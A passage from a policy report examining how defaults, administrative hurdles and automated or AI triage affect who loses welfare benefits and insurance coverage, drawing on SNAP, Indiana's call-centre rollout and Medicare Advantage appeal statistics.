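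Averages like these are too high if researchers and journals publish mainly the experiments that work. The argument over this publication bias began with a 2022 review of 212 publications on nudges of all kinds, which reported an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They judged the evidence for that group inconclusive.

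Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also estimated average effects close to zero for nudges as a whole, but named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism. They stressed how much the effects vary. If the bias is severe, the effects of most individual nudges could fall anywhere from one standard deviation below the average to one above it.

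Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the corrections. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if most effects are small, the methods imply that a great many negative results went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did a little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. An analysis of only the positive results, allowing for selective publication, put the average effect at 0.37. Because it excludes nudges that backfired, that figure can't be the average for all nudges. The statistics blog Data Colada argues that any average of such different experiments is meaningless.

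*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison of nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two organisations that run nudges for governments. The researchers had complete records of those trials, which avoids the problem of unpublished studies. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the complete records. However, the 126 trials mostly tested things like reminders and redesigned letters, and almost none changed a default.

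The best published averages for defaults are therefore around 0.6 to 0.7, and the true figure is probably lower. Defaults seem to outperform information. *Small on average* (Busch, 2026) describes a review of 110 food-choice studies in which defaults and availability consistently beat labels and campaigns. But *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a review of 14 earlier reviews that found no reliable way to tell which nudges work, so an official can't look up how strongly a particular default will hold and would have to measure it.

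### When nobody shows you the choice

In the credit card questions, people could see every option and change the answer with a click, and the difference between a correct and a wrong default was 16 points. Suntasia's customers had to open a letter, understand it and act on it, and the difference was 63 points. People seem more likely to stay with a default when they are less aware that they have a choice. The two settings differ in many other ways, but this pattern fits the subscription records, in which people cancelled once they had to look.

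Someone passed over by a triage system may notice even less than Suntasia's customers did. An applicant who misses a benefit interview has usually been sent a notice, but a claimant whose file the office closed unread may get nothing, or a standard refusal with no sign that nobody read the file. People will therefore probably stick with the default more often in triage than in most experiments. In the made-up benefits office, 40% of the missed people in the better-advised group contested the decision. That figure seems high, since fewer than 37% of Suntasia's customers cancelled even after receiving a letter.

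On the other hand, people in a triage queue have usually asked for something. A claimant who needs the money for rent is more motivated than someone who has half forgotten a discount club, and the Instagram user who reported the deepfake appealed twice. A claimant like this will chase a missing payment, but may only learn that the claim is "closed" and may reasonably assume that an officer considered it and said no. Taking the default as advice in this way could discourage people who had a good case.

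Contesting a decision is also less certain to work than cancelling a subscription. Suntasia's customers had to make one call or post one form to stop the charges. A claimant who complains may have to argue the case and could still lose, so starting a complaint takes more determination.

The effect on inequality is harder to predict. In the made-up office, the gap between the groups disappeared when nobody found out they had been passed over. Telling people would help everyone, but the Suntasia letters suggest it would help the better-off more. A short, plain notice might narrow that difference, but we can't tell from the case by how much, because the court sent everyone the same long letter.

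Changing the default avoided the problem for Suntasia's customers because the same choice was right for nearly all of them. Unread claims include both good and bad ones, and the office doesn't know which are which. According to an earlier draft of the Suntasia paper, quoted in the law blog post *Reading list* (2014), changing defaults is no cure-all when the best choice is less clear. An automatic remedy therefore needs some way to tell good claims from bad ones.

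The people who set default rules may not realise how much those rules affect what others do. Sunstein describes an experiment in which more than 2,800 American adults had to steer other people towards a particular option. They could do this by making it the default, but most didn't. About 60% didn't realise that more people would choose an option if it was the default. An official who closes unread files because "anyone can complain" may sincerely expect most people with a good case to complain.

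## Who loses benefits when human help becomes harder to reach?

An official who closes unread files may also believe that the people who give up need the money least. Economists have developed this argument in detail, and researchers have tested it on American welfare programmes that made caseworkers harder or easier to reach. None of these programmes used AI triage, but they recorded who dropped out.

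### The case for hurdles

A government usually can't see how much a benefit would help a person. It can check a payslip, but not cash earnings or pain. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that an ordeal, or burden placed on applicants, can make up for some of this missing information. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain 10. If applying reduces well-being by 11 units, the second person stays away and the first still gains 89. The office has distinguished between two people who looked identical on paper, and it can spend the savings on a larger benefit. The paper suggested that the tedious procedures in many welfare programmes may work this way.

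Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* (2019) applied the idea to health care. If a free clinic has a long queue, people with mild complaints decide it isn't worth the wait, and seriously ill people with money pay to be seen elsewhere. That leaves patients who are both poor and seriously ill, the ones the clinic wants to serve. He cites a trial in Kenya in which researchers handed some families chlorine for their drinking water and gave others a voucher to redeem at the local market. Having to walk to the market greatly reduced the amount of chlorine handed out, but hardly reduced the amount used to treat water.

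The argument works only if the hurdle is about as hard for needy people as for everyone else, or easier. Suppose one person would gain 10 units from a benefit and another would gain 100. The required interview is a burden of 5 units for the first, who works from home and answers the phone, and 105 for the second, who would lose a shift. Only the first person applies. Zeckhauser gives the similar case of a severely ill single mother with three young children, who would benefit greatly from care but can't easily wait for it. Nichols and Zeckhauser conceded that any workable restrictions would turn away some of the people a programme is meant to help.

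Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2018), in *Take-up and Targeting*, compare this theory with its main rival, a behavioural economics theory that predicts hurdles deter the needier people. In that theory, a shortage of money or time uses up the attention that paperwork requires. A parent who is working out which bill to leave unpaid is more likely to forget a deadline, and forgetting it is a poor indication of how much she needs the food.

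### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to process applications and renewals for SNAP (food aid), Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, or TANF (cash aid for poor families with children). The governor, Mitch Daniels, had complained of fraud, errors and poor service in the old system. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes the new one.

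Previously, each caseworker had a set group of families, met them in person and guided them through the process. The state moved about 1,500 of its 2,200 welfare staff to IBM's call centres, where software put tasks into a statewide queue. People applied online or by phone and spoke to a different operator each time they called.

The software scanned documents and assigned tasks, but it was not AI. No model predicted who needed attention, and the state still made the final decisions on eligibility. People lost a caseworker who knew their case and could fix a mistake before it caused harm.

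Operators often treated an error on a form as a refusal to cooperate, which could end in a rejected application or the loss of benefits, and the notices didn't specify the error. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Some operators were so far behind that they recommended refusals just to make their work look punctual. One woman with terminal cancer lost her benefits after missing her renewal interview because she was in hospital, even though she had phoned to explain.

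IBM's system began in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007 and reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties by May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, ended the contract that December, and then gave decisions back to local offices.

### Measuring the damage

Wu and Meyer used the counties that never got the system to estimate what would have happened without it. There were 33, but they left out the two most populous, which were too unlike the rest. The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the remaining 31, but the comparison is still valid if enrolment in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had risen and fallen together for 18 years.

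The comparison matters because the rollout overlapped with the Great Recession, when more people everywhere needed help. Suppose two counties each start with 1,000 recipients, and a year later the county without automation has 1,200 and the automated one has 1,020. A before-and-after count would show a 2% rise in the automated county, even though it has 15% fewer recipients than it would have had without automation.

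That was the actual shortfall in SNAP after one year. The shortfall was 24% for TANF and 4% for Medicaid. Wu and Meyer found a similar result for SNAP when they also compared the automated counties with counties just across the state border.

The TANF gap had disappeared six years after the rollout, probably because lifetime limits mean that few families stay on the programme for long. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after Indiana scrapped the system, but this effect is small. Even the early drop in Medicaid enrolment could have been chance, according to a stricter test that allowed for whole regions of the state moving together.

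The same call centres did much more harm to TANF than to SNAP or Medicaid, perhaps because TANF families had to renew every six months and report every change in income in between. SNAP recipients renewed every six to 12 months, and Medicaid recipients usually once a year. But TANF families were also worse off, so they may have found the new system harder to cope with.

To separate the two explanations, Wu and Meyer followed people who were receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over the next three years, these people's enrolment fell by 11.5% in TANF, 4.2% in SNAP and hardly at all in Medicaid. Since they were the same people, most of the difference must come from how much each programme required of them.

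Automation may also have reduced enrolment in a programme that IBM didn't handle. The number of people receiving Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2% to 3% in the automated counties. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers had been telling people about this benefit.

### Leavers and newcomers

Indiana's hurdles did put off some people who needed help less, as ordeal theory predicts. After the rollout, new SNAP recipients in the automated counties had incomes 8.9% lower than expected from the comparison counties and were more often disabled, which suggests that better-off people had stopped applying or given up. But some of these new recipients had probably lost their benefits at renewal and signed up again, which would also make the group look poorer.

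The people who left SNAP were needier too. Their earlier incomes were 7.9% lower than expected from the comparison, 5.1% more of them were disabled, and they had been receiving 3.6% more in benefits. The pattern was similar but less clear for TANF and Medicaid.

The people who wrongly lost SNAP benefits were mostly the needier ones, but an official who looked only at the remaining recipients would have missed this. Those recipients' earlier incomes were 2.8% lower than expected, so the programme seemed to be reaching poorer people than before. Indiana's overpayment rate also fell sharply compared with the national rate, and some of the people the system deterred were probably ineligible.

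Counties with above-average poverty also lost more, with falls about eight percentage points larger in SNAP and 14 points larger in TANF. Falls were smaller where unemployment was high, perhaps because people without jobs have fewer payslips to send in.

### One missed phone call

Indiana changed so much at once that it's hard to say which change did the most harm, but studies of the SNAP interview isolate a single step. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* (Homonoff 2024) reports the outcomes of applications in Los Angeles County in 2018 and 2019.

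| Outcome | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 43.5% |
| Refused for a missed interview | 33.7% |
| Refused for missing proof of income | 8.3% |
| Refused for other reasons | 8.0% |
| Refused as ineligible | 6.5% |

The county chose each interview time, and a caseworker then called up to three times. Some of the people who missed the calls may have been ineligible, but the county never found out. Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, found that working households missed interviews much more often than unemployed ones. This could be because people with jobs need food aid less, as a defender of such hurdles might argue, but it is also hard to take a caseworker's call in the middle of a shift. People without stable housing missed interviews about as often as people with it, which is hard to explain if people missed interviews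 because they needed aid less.

Giannella and colleagues then ran an experiment with 65,000 applicants in 2020 and 2021. Everyone got an interview appointment in the usual way, and a randomly chosen group also got a phone number they could call when it suited them to be interviewed by the caseworker who answered. Approvals within the 30-day limit rose by 6.2 percentage points, from about 48% to 54%, although only half of the group called. The share approved within five days doubled, from 14% to 28%.

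Many people in the other group who were initially refused applied again, and after five months the gap had narrowed to 2.2 points. So for every 100 people offered the line, roughly six got an on-time approval they would otherwise have missed, and two of those six would still have had no benefits months later without it.

The line still helped when applications jumped unexpectedly at the end of 2020. Applicants without the number did no worse once the line opened at their local office, so it does not seem to have taken caseworkers away from them. The county did not relax its checks, and the extra approvals went to people who appeared eligible. If anything, the line most helped applicants who qualified for emergency benefits, which generally means having almost no income or savings. Fixed appointments had therefore done a poor job of screening out the people who needed help least.

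Indiana and Los Angeles both used call centres, and neither gave callers their own caseworker. But Los Angeles County hired more staff as demand rose, and the person who answered could finish the interview during that call.

### Losing benefits at renewal

San Francisco requires SNAP recipients to interview again and renew their benefits every year by the end of a calendar month. Homonoff and Jason Somerville studied two years of these renewals. About half failed, although 94% of the failed cases had earnings below the limit and about two-thirds had no wages at all. Half of the people who failed were back on SNAP within months. Most of those who returned had probably been eligible all along, since otherwise their circumstances would have had to change twice in that time.

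The city spread the interviews over the month at random to even out its staff's workload. Someone with an appointment on the 1st had four weeks to rebook a missed call or find a missing document, while someone with an appointment on the 28th had a few days at most. About 51% of people with the earliest dates renewed successfully, compared with about 42% of those with the latest. Because the dates were random, the two groups were equally needy to begin with. Roughly a quarter of those who failed because of a late date stayed off SNAP long term.

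In *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025) matched applicants from Los Angeles and recipients from San Francisco to their credit records and followed them for three years. They found that people who failed because of a late date lost an average of about $550 in the first year, and those who stayed off benefits for the whole year lost more than $2,000.

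Their study tests ordeal theory more directly than a comparison of incomes does. If hurdles screen out people who would gain little, the people shut out should lose little. In Los Angeles, the group offered the phone line owed about $150 less on credit cards after three years than the other group. That average includes everyone whose application had the same result either way. Only about six in every 100 were approved because of the line, so if they account for the whole difference, each of them owed roughly $2,400 less, about half of what applicants typically owed at the start. They were also ten percentage points less likely to be behind on a card payment.

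In San Francisco, people who failed to renew because of a late interview date had about $500 more credit card debt in the following year, close to what they had lost in benefits. Their credit scores fell by about 15 points. These estimates are less certain than the ones for Los Angeles. Homonoff and colleagues found no effect on bankruptcies in either place.

The calculation assumes that the phone line changed people's finances only by getting them approved for benefits, which seems reasonable for a change this narrow. More surprisingly, the gap in debt kept growing for three years, even though many people who were first refused got benefits soon afterwards. Interest and late fees may explain some of that growth. The fixed interviews also shut out people with and without earnings at about the same rate, so they didn't screen people by income.

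### Proving that you work

Work requirements are a hurdle meant to get people into jobs. SNAP applies them to adults without dependants whom it considers able to work. Recipients have to document their hours or their exemption, so someone who works enough can still lose benefits over the paperwork.

Cook, Cox and East (2026), in *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden, and Procedural Denials*, used records from one state in the mountain-plains region. The work requirements at the time exempted people aged 50 and over, and the government had sometimes waived them for everyone else. Cook and colleagues compared the two age groups with and without a waiver and found that the requirements increased both procedural denials and denials overall.

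*Screening Out the Needy* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, used records from five states and found that work requirements cut SNAP participation by 7% without increasing employment. People on low incomes were especially likely to drop out. The paper estimated that the social cost exceeded the budget savings. Public Health Post's *When Food Stamps Fall Short* reports that in Connecticut, adults with no net income were twice as likely to lose SNAP as those with above-median incomes. People in their forties with several chronic conditions were five times as likely to leave as younger, healthier recipients.

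A law passed in July 2025 has since expanded SNAP's work requirements for people aged 50 to 64 and ended exemptions for veterans and homeless people, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Cort (2026), in *SNAP's Updated Work Requirements*, defends the change as a route to upward mobility and notes that the rules have applied in every state since 1 June 2026. The studies above all cover the earlier rules, so they can't show how many people the new ones will affect.

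States have little reason to look for the people they wrongly refuse. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, by a think tank that opposes the SNAP cuts, notes that the program's official error rate doesn't count eligible households that an office turned away, including those refused for missing a procedural step. A state can therefore lower its error rate by refusing more doubtful cases, even if many of them are eligible.

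### Why the studies disagree

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran an experiment with 30,000 older people who probably qualified for SNAP but hadn't enrolled. Of those who heard nothing, 6% enrolled within nine months. A letter saying that they probably qualified raised this to 11%, and a letter that also offered help applying raised it to 18%. The people who joined because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled on their own. So the usual barriers had mainly been keeping out better-off people, as ordeal theory predicts. But the researchers also saw signs that needier people made bigger mistakes about whether to apply, so they didn't conclude that the barriers were harmless.

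When the US Social Security Administration closed local offices where staff had helped people apply for disability benefits, the number of people receiving those benefits nearby fell by 16%, according to Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019). The biggest losses were among people with little education and moderately severe conditions. Applications fell by only 10%, so many of the people who dropped out would have qualified.

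To explain such conflicts, Wu and Meyer suggest that a hurdle deters both the people who need help least, because the help isn't worth the effort, and those who need it most, because they can't manage the hurdle. Which group is larger depends on who faces the hurdle. First-time applicants include many people who need only a little help, while people renewing are mostly those who have needed it for a long time.

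In a made-up example, a hurdle removes one in five of the least needy people, one in five of the neediest, and one in 20 of those in between.

| | First-time applicants | Lost | People renewing | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least needy | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| In between | 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Neediest | 100 | 20 | 500 | 100 |

At first application, 100 of the 140 people lost are among the least needy, so the hurdle looks well designed. At renewal, 100 of the 140 are among the neediest. A researcher who combined the two stages would find equal losses among the neediest and the least needy, and might conclude that the hurdle doesn't sort people by need. Even at first application, one in five of the neediest people goes without, but they are harder to notice because there are fewer of them.

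This fits the SNAP results well. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied people who had never applied. Homonoff and Somerville studied renewals and found that the needier people were more likely to lose benefits.

The distinction between first applications and renewals doesn't quite fit Deshpande and Li, who studied office closures that affected first applications. However, people who apply for disability benefits are mostly ill or injured already, so as a group they look more like the renewal side of the table. The applicants in the Los Angeles experiment had also already sent in a form, and many people with little need had probably dropped out before then. The stage seems to matter mainly because it indicates who is still in the pool.

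### From call centres to AI triage

An office that uses AI to decide which files staff read could therefore do more harm at renewal than at first application, even with the same model and the same miss rate. People renewing are more likely to depend on the money and have already budgeted it for rent. Indiana's experience also suggests checking new applicants and existing recipients separately, because the average recipient can look poorer while the neediest are losing their benefits.

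The defence of ordeals applies less well to AI triage. An ordeal sorts people because they decide for themselves whether a benefit is worth the trouble. A claimant whose file a model ranks too low makes no such decision, so being passed over is no evidence of how much she wants the money. Complaining could still work as an ordeal, but only for people who know they have something to complain about. Zeckhauser adds that an ordeal sorts poorly when people misjudge how much they would gain.

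He also doesn't count an automated phone menu as an ordeal if the office saves more on staff than callers would pay to reach a person, because the menu's purpose is then efficiency. An office could defend AI triage in the same way. But how much people would pay depends on how much money they have, and a claimant with $10 to last until Friday can't offer $20 for a caseworker's time, however badly they need it.

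The size of Indiana's losses doesn't carry over to AI triage either. IBM's system made help harder to reach for everyone in a county, whereas a triage model keeps human attention for the people it selects. A good model might have detected that a recipient was in hospital and sent her file to a caseworker, but nobody in these studies tried that. Triage may also be harder to study, because an office that switches every claimant to a new model at once leaves no comparison group like the counties in Indiana's uneven rollout.

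Automation can also take over some of the paperwork. The American Economic Association's *Work Requirements in Transfer Programs* (2026), a set of conference abstracts, includes a study by Morgan Henderson and colleagues of the two states that had imposed work requirements in Medicaid. Arkansas searched government databases to check whether people were working or exempt, and counted between 71% and 92% of them as compliant each month. People whose jobs didn't show up in the databases had to report for themselves. Georgia made everyone do so, and only 1.9% of the estimated 345,000 eligible people enrolled. The programmes also differed in that Georgia's was for newly eligible people, while Arkansas's covered people who already had insurance. But Henderson and colleagues estimate from the Arkansas records that if everyone there had needed to report by hand, only 2.3% would have done so.

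## Who appeals a refusal, and who wins?

When a family loses food aid over a missed interview, the office's records usually show only a closed case. American health insurers keep fuller records because federal rules require many of them to report how many requests they refuse, how many refusals are appealed, and how many appeals succeed. People and software make these refusals together, so the figures don't measure the errors of AI triage alone. The health department's inspector general blamed both human and software error for refusals that Medicare's rules should have prevented, according to Ropes & Gray's *Medicare Advantage Regulatory Scrutiny Keeps Pace with Growth* (2022).

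### Nine in every hundred

The fullest record of appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run Medicare plans. Medicare pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, and the inspector general worries this may encourage them to limit care. Nearly all members need prior authorisation for some services, such as hospital stays or chemotherapy.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year in full or in part. Patients or their clinics appealed 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. Of the appeals, 80.7% (about 380,000) succeeded at least partly.

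Of every 100 refusals, 11 were appealed, and insurers reversed nine of those and upheld two. The share appealed has grown from 7.5% in 2019, and more than eight in ten appeals have succeeded in every year since then. The share also varies widely by insurer. In 2024, members of CVS Health's plans or their clinics appealed 19.9% of refusals, compared with 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals.

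### What the reversal rate can't tell us

Appeals probably contain an unusually large share of wrong refusals, because a doctor with extensive records and an obvious mistake to point to is more likely to appeal than one whose request was doubtful from the start. If 80.7% of the refusals that nobody appealed were also wrong, insurers would have wrongly refused another 2.9 million requests, but the true number is probably lower.

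We can learn very little from the record without some assumption about the refusals that were never appealed. If all of those were right, appealing every refusal would have led insurers to reverse only 9% of the total, compared with 98% if all of those were wrong.

Still, even if only one in ten untested refusals was wrong, about 360,000 mistakes went uncorrected, nearly as many as insurers corrected.

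For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS inspector general checked refusals whether or not anyone had appealed them, to find out how many were wrong. Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage* explains the method. Investigators randomly picked 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and kept 247 after dropping ineligible cases. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them. The reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

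That is about 32 cases, so the true share could plausibly have been from 9% to 17%. That range is far below 80.7%, as we would expect if people mostly appeal their stronger cases.

Insurers probably left at least as many wrong refusals in place as they corrected, according to a rough estimate that combines the two sources. In 2019, insurers reversed about six of every 100 refusals on appeal, and the investigators would have called 13 of every 100 wrong. If all six reversals were among those 13, seven wrong refusals stood. If some of the six succeeded for another reason, more than seven did.

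More people appeal now, which should help. If 13% of refusals were still wrong in 2024, about 530,000 were mistakes, and the 380,000 reversals would have left at least 150,000 of them uncorrected. This is a rough estimate because the 13% comes from one week's sample in 2019, and insurers may have behaved differently in 2024.

The calculation leaves a gap between 150,000 and 530,000 because a reversal isn't always a corrected mistake. As KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the clinic supplied with the appeal. In that case, the insurer was right to refuse on the evidence it had, but the patient still waited for care they were entitled to. Nor does an insurer's decision to uphold its own refusal prove that the refusal was right.

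### Nursing homes and long-term hospitals

In June 2026 the inspector general published two reports on patients who needed further care after leaving hospital. One, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation for people not yet ready to go home. It used June 2024 data from 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The rates below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

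| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversed per 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 |

Appeals succeeded most often in the kind of care with the fewest appeals. Selection would produce this pattern, because when more people appeal, a larger share of the cases are weak. But the comparison covers only three kinds of care, which also differ in other ways.

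The 95% figure may also reflect insurers' incentives. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals might give in rather than let a case go to an independent reviewer, because losing there would hurt the plan's public star rating. Insurers could then refuse a nursing home stay at little risk and pay for it only if someone appealed. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look similar if clinics had sent better records with the appeal.

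According to AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general thought that some patients had been refused care they needed, and wrote that the rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed refusals issued by NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, according to the hospital engineers' society ASHE. The reversals don't show that the algorithm caused the refusals.

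Even people who won their appeals had lost time waiting for a decision. Those who appealed a nursing facility refusal waited six days on average, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates* from AHCA/NCAL, a trade group for nursing homes. They generally spent that time in a hospital bed with their recovery on hold, and many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge for hospital stays.

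### Why other insurers reverse fewer refusals

Since March 2026, insurers in several federal programmes have had to post their approval and reversal rates online. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures from the largest insurers. Appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43% in plans sold on the federal Marketplace, where people without employer insurance can buy coverage.

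The reported success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals fell from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, but the two figures are calculated differently, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean appeals became harder to win. The 2024 figure counts every appeal equally. Insurers didn't have to report how many appeals they received in 2025, so KFF weighted each insurer's rate by its number of members.

An average weighted by members can understate the share of appeals that insurers grant. If two insurers each have a million members, and one grants 90% of 90,000 appeals while the other grants 40% of 10,000, together they grant 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by members is 65%. This may have happened with the real figures, since in 2025 Kaiser granted only 40% of appeals while Centene granted more than 90%, and Kaiser's members had rarely appealed the year before.

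The newer figures also leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and companies may have counted later rounds of appeal differently, so the figures don't reliably show whether appeals became harder to win. The gap between types of insurance is more believable, though it may exist partly because Medicare Advantage insurers must send the refusals they uphold to an independent reviewer.

The idea that people appeal only their strongest cases fits the Marketplace least well. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment. Insurers refused about 85 million in-network bills, and people appealed around 263,000, or three in every 1,000. Insurers upheld their refusals in 66% of these appeals, whereas nearly all the appeals should have succeeded if people had challenged only the most obvious mistakes.

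One explanation is that people appeal the bills that are hardest to pay, whether or not the refusal was wrong. Another is that insurers don't report a bill as refused if the clinic corrects a mistake, such as a misspelled name, then resubmits the bill and gets paid. Many of the mistakes that are easiest to fix have therefore left the record before anyone files a formal appeal. Also, about 13% of the reasons insurers gave for refusals were that the plan excluded the service, which an appeal is unlikely to change.

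Traditional Medicare, a public programme, required prior authorisation for only a few services in 2022. People appealed 6.4% of its refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, such as powered wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals but won 63.9% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance rides, they appealed 19.6% of refusals and won 26.3% of those appeals. As in private insurance, most refusals went unappealed, and the success rate depended partly on which cases reached an appeal.

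### Who gets refused in the first place

American law requires most private insurance to cover screenings and other preventive care at no charge, so a refused claim can leave a patient with a bill for care that should have been free. In *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) studied 1.5 million privately insured patients who had such care between 2017 and 2020.

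Insurers refused 2.11% of claims from households with incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% from those with $100,000 or more. Differences in where people lived, which insurer they had and what care they received explained some of that gap, but after adjusting for them, the odds of a refusal were still 43% higher for the poorest group. Insurers also refused claims from Asian, Hispanic and Black patients more often than claims from white patients, and a smaller gap remained after the same adjustment. People with less education had more of their claims refused too, but that difference disappeared after adjustment.

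The study can't show whether insurers treated people differently. Poorer patients may have had cheaper plans that refused more, even from the same insurer, or may have used clinics that made more billing errors. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medical Claim Denial Disparities Across Payers and Safety Net Providers* describes a study of 234.2 million claims that found a similar pattern. Insurers initially refused more claims from safety-net providers, the hospitals and clinics that treat many poor patients, than from others.

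Doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of refused claims. The median unpaid amount on a refused claim was $412 for low-income patients and $365 for high-income patients. Some doctors write off such bills, so patients may not have paid the full amount.

### Who contests, and how much it changes

The same three researchers followed up in 2025 with a study of 51,299 refused claims from 2017 to 2019. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports that patients with household incomes below $50,000, and their clinics, were less likely to contest a refusal than higher-income patients and their clinics, and won less often when they did.

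Higher-income households were only slightly more likely to win. Those making more than $100,000 got a refusal reversed 52% of the time, compared with 48% for those making less than $50,000, according to Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed*. These must be shares of contested refusals, because people contested only about a quarter of all refusals, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025). A successful challenge saved the patient $136 on average, about 40% of what they owed.

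At the refusal rates in the 2024 study, insurers would refuse 211 of 10,000 claims from poorer patients and 102 of 10,000 from richer ones. If patients in each group contest a quarter of their refusals and win at the rates above, 186 refusals stand for the poorer group and 89 for the richer one. If the poorer patients contest only half as often, 198 of theirs stand. In either case the poorer group has about twice as many standing refusals, and most of that gap exists before anyone contests a refusal.

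The income bands and types of care in the two studies don't match exactly, so the totals are only illustrative. But they suggest that an insurer would remove only a small part of the inequality by helping poorer patients appeal as often as richer ones. It would do more by refusing fewer valid claims from poorer patients.

Patients from minority groups contested refusals less often than white patients but won more often, although Black and Hispanic patients saved less money on average. The researchers suggest that some minority patients may have contested only clearly wrong refusals, and that some patients faced barriers to contesting, such as discrimination or a clinic with few staff. Both could be true, and in either case some people with good cases may never have contested them, despite the higher success rate.

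Education made no difference to whether people contested or won, which may be because patients weren't always the ones doing the work. Horný said the researchers had first pictured patients contesting refusals themselves, then realised that clinics often have more reason to do so, because collecting from one large insurer is easier than chasing many patients for small amounts. The records don't show who started each challenge.

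If clinics do much of the contesting, a patient's chances depend heavily on the clinic's billing office, as they did in the Medicare trial WISeR. Hoagland told Think Global Health that a doctor can sometimes fix a refusal just by resubmitting the claim with two diagnoses swapped, though even that takes time. A patient whose clinic lacks the staff to do this may be billed because of an error they couldn't have spotted.

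### Why people let a refusal stand

Surveys put the appeal rate much higher than insurers' records do. Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults in 2025. One in five said an insurer had refused care a doctor recommended for them or a relative in the past year, and about half of that group had challenged the refusal. Insurers' records count every refused claim, including small ones a patient may never have heard about, while surveys count the refusals people remember, and people are probably more likely to remember those they challenged.

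People who didn't appeal often thought it would make no difference. Many also doubted that they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta 2024), an earlier survey of insured adults, found that among those who hadn't challenged a bill, more than half of low-income people and more than half of younger adults didn't know their rights or whom to contact. A clearer letter might make these things easier to learn.

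People who thought an appeal was pointless had some reason to think so. Among people in the 2025 survey who challenged a refusal issued before treatment, 30% got the care approved, a quarter got something else approved, and a third still got nothing. Nearly 80% of those who had received an answer had waited at least two weeks for it. Some people contesting bills said their clinic had threatened to send the debt to collectors in the meantime. One man in his thirties paid for his refused lab tests because he was busy and afraid the debt would hurt his credit record.

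Results can be very different when someone else contests the refusal. *Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care Among People Who are Low-Income* describes a programme in New York City in which health advocates helped insured low-income people. The advocates resolved 81% of the 22 refusals of medically necessary care that their clients brought. One client needed a special prosthetic for knee surgery because of an infection, and her insurer had refused it. The advocate found that the provider had used the wrong billing code, and helped to resubmit the request. The sample is very small, and people who find an advocate may have better cases than most. But the client probably could not have discovered the wrong code by herself.

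### Appeals written by software

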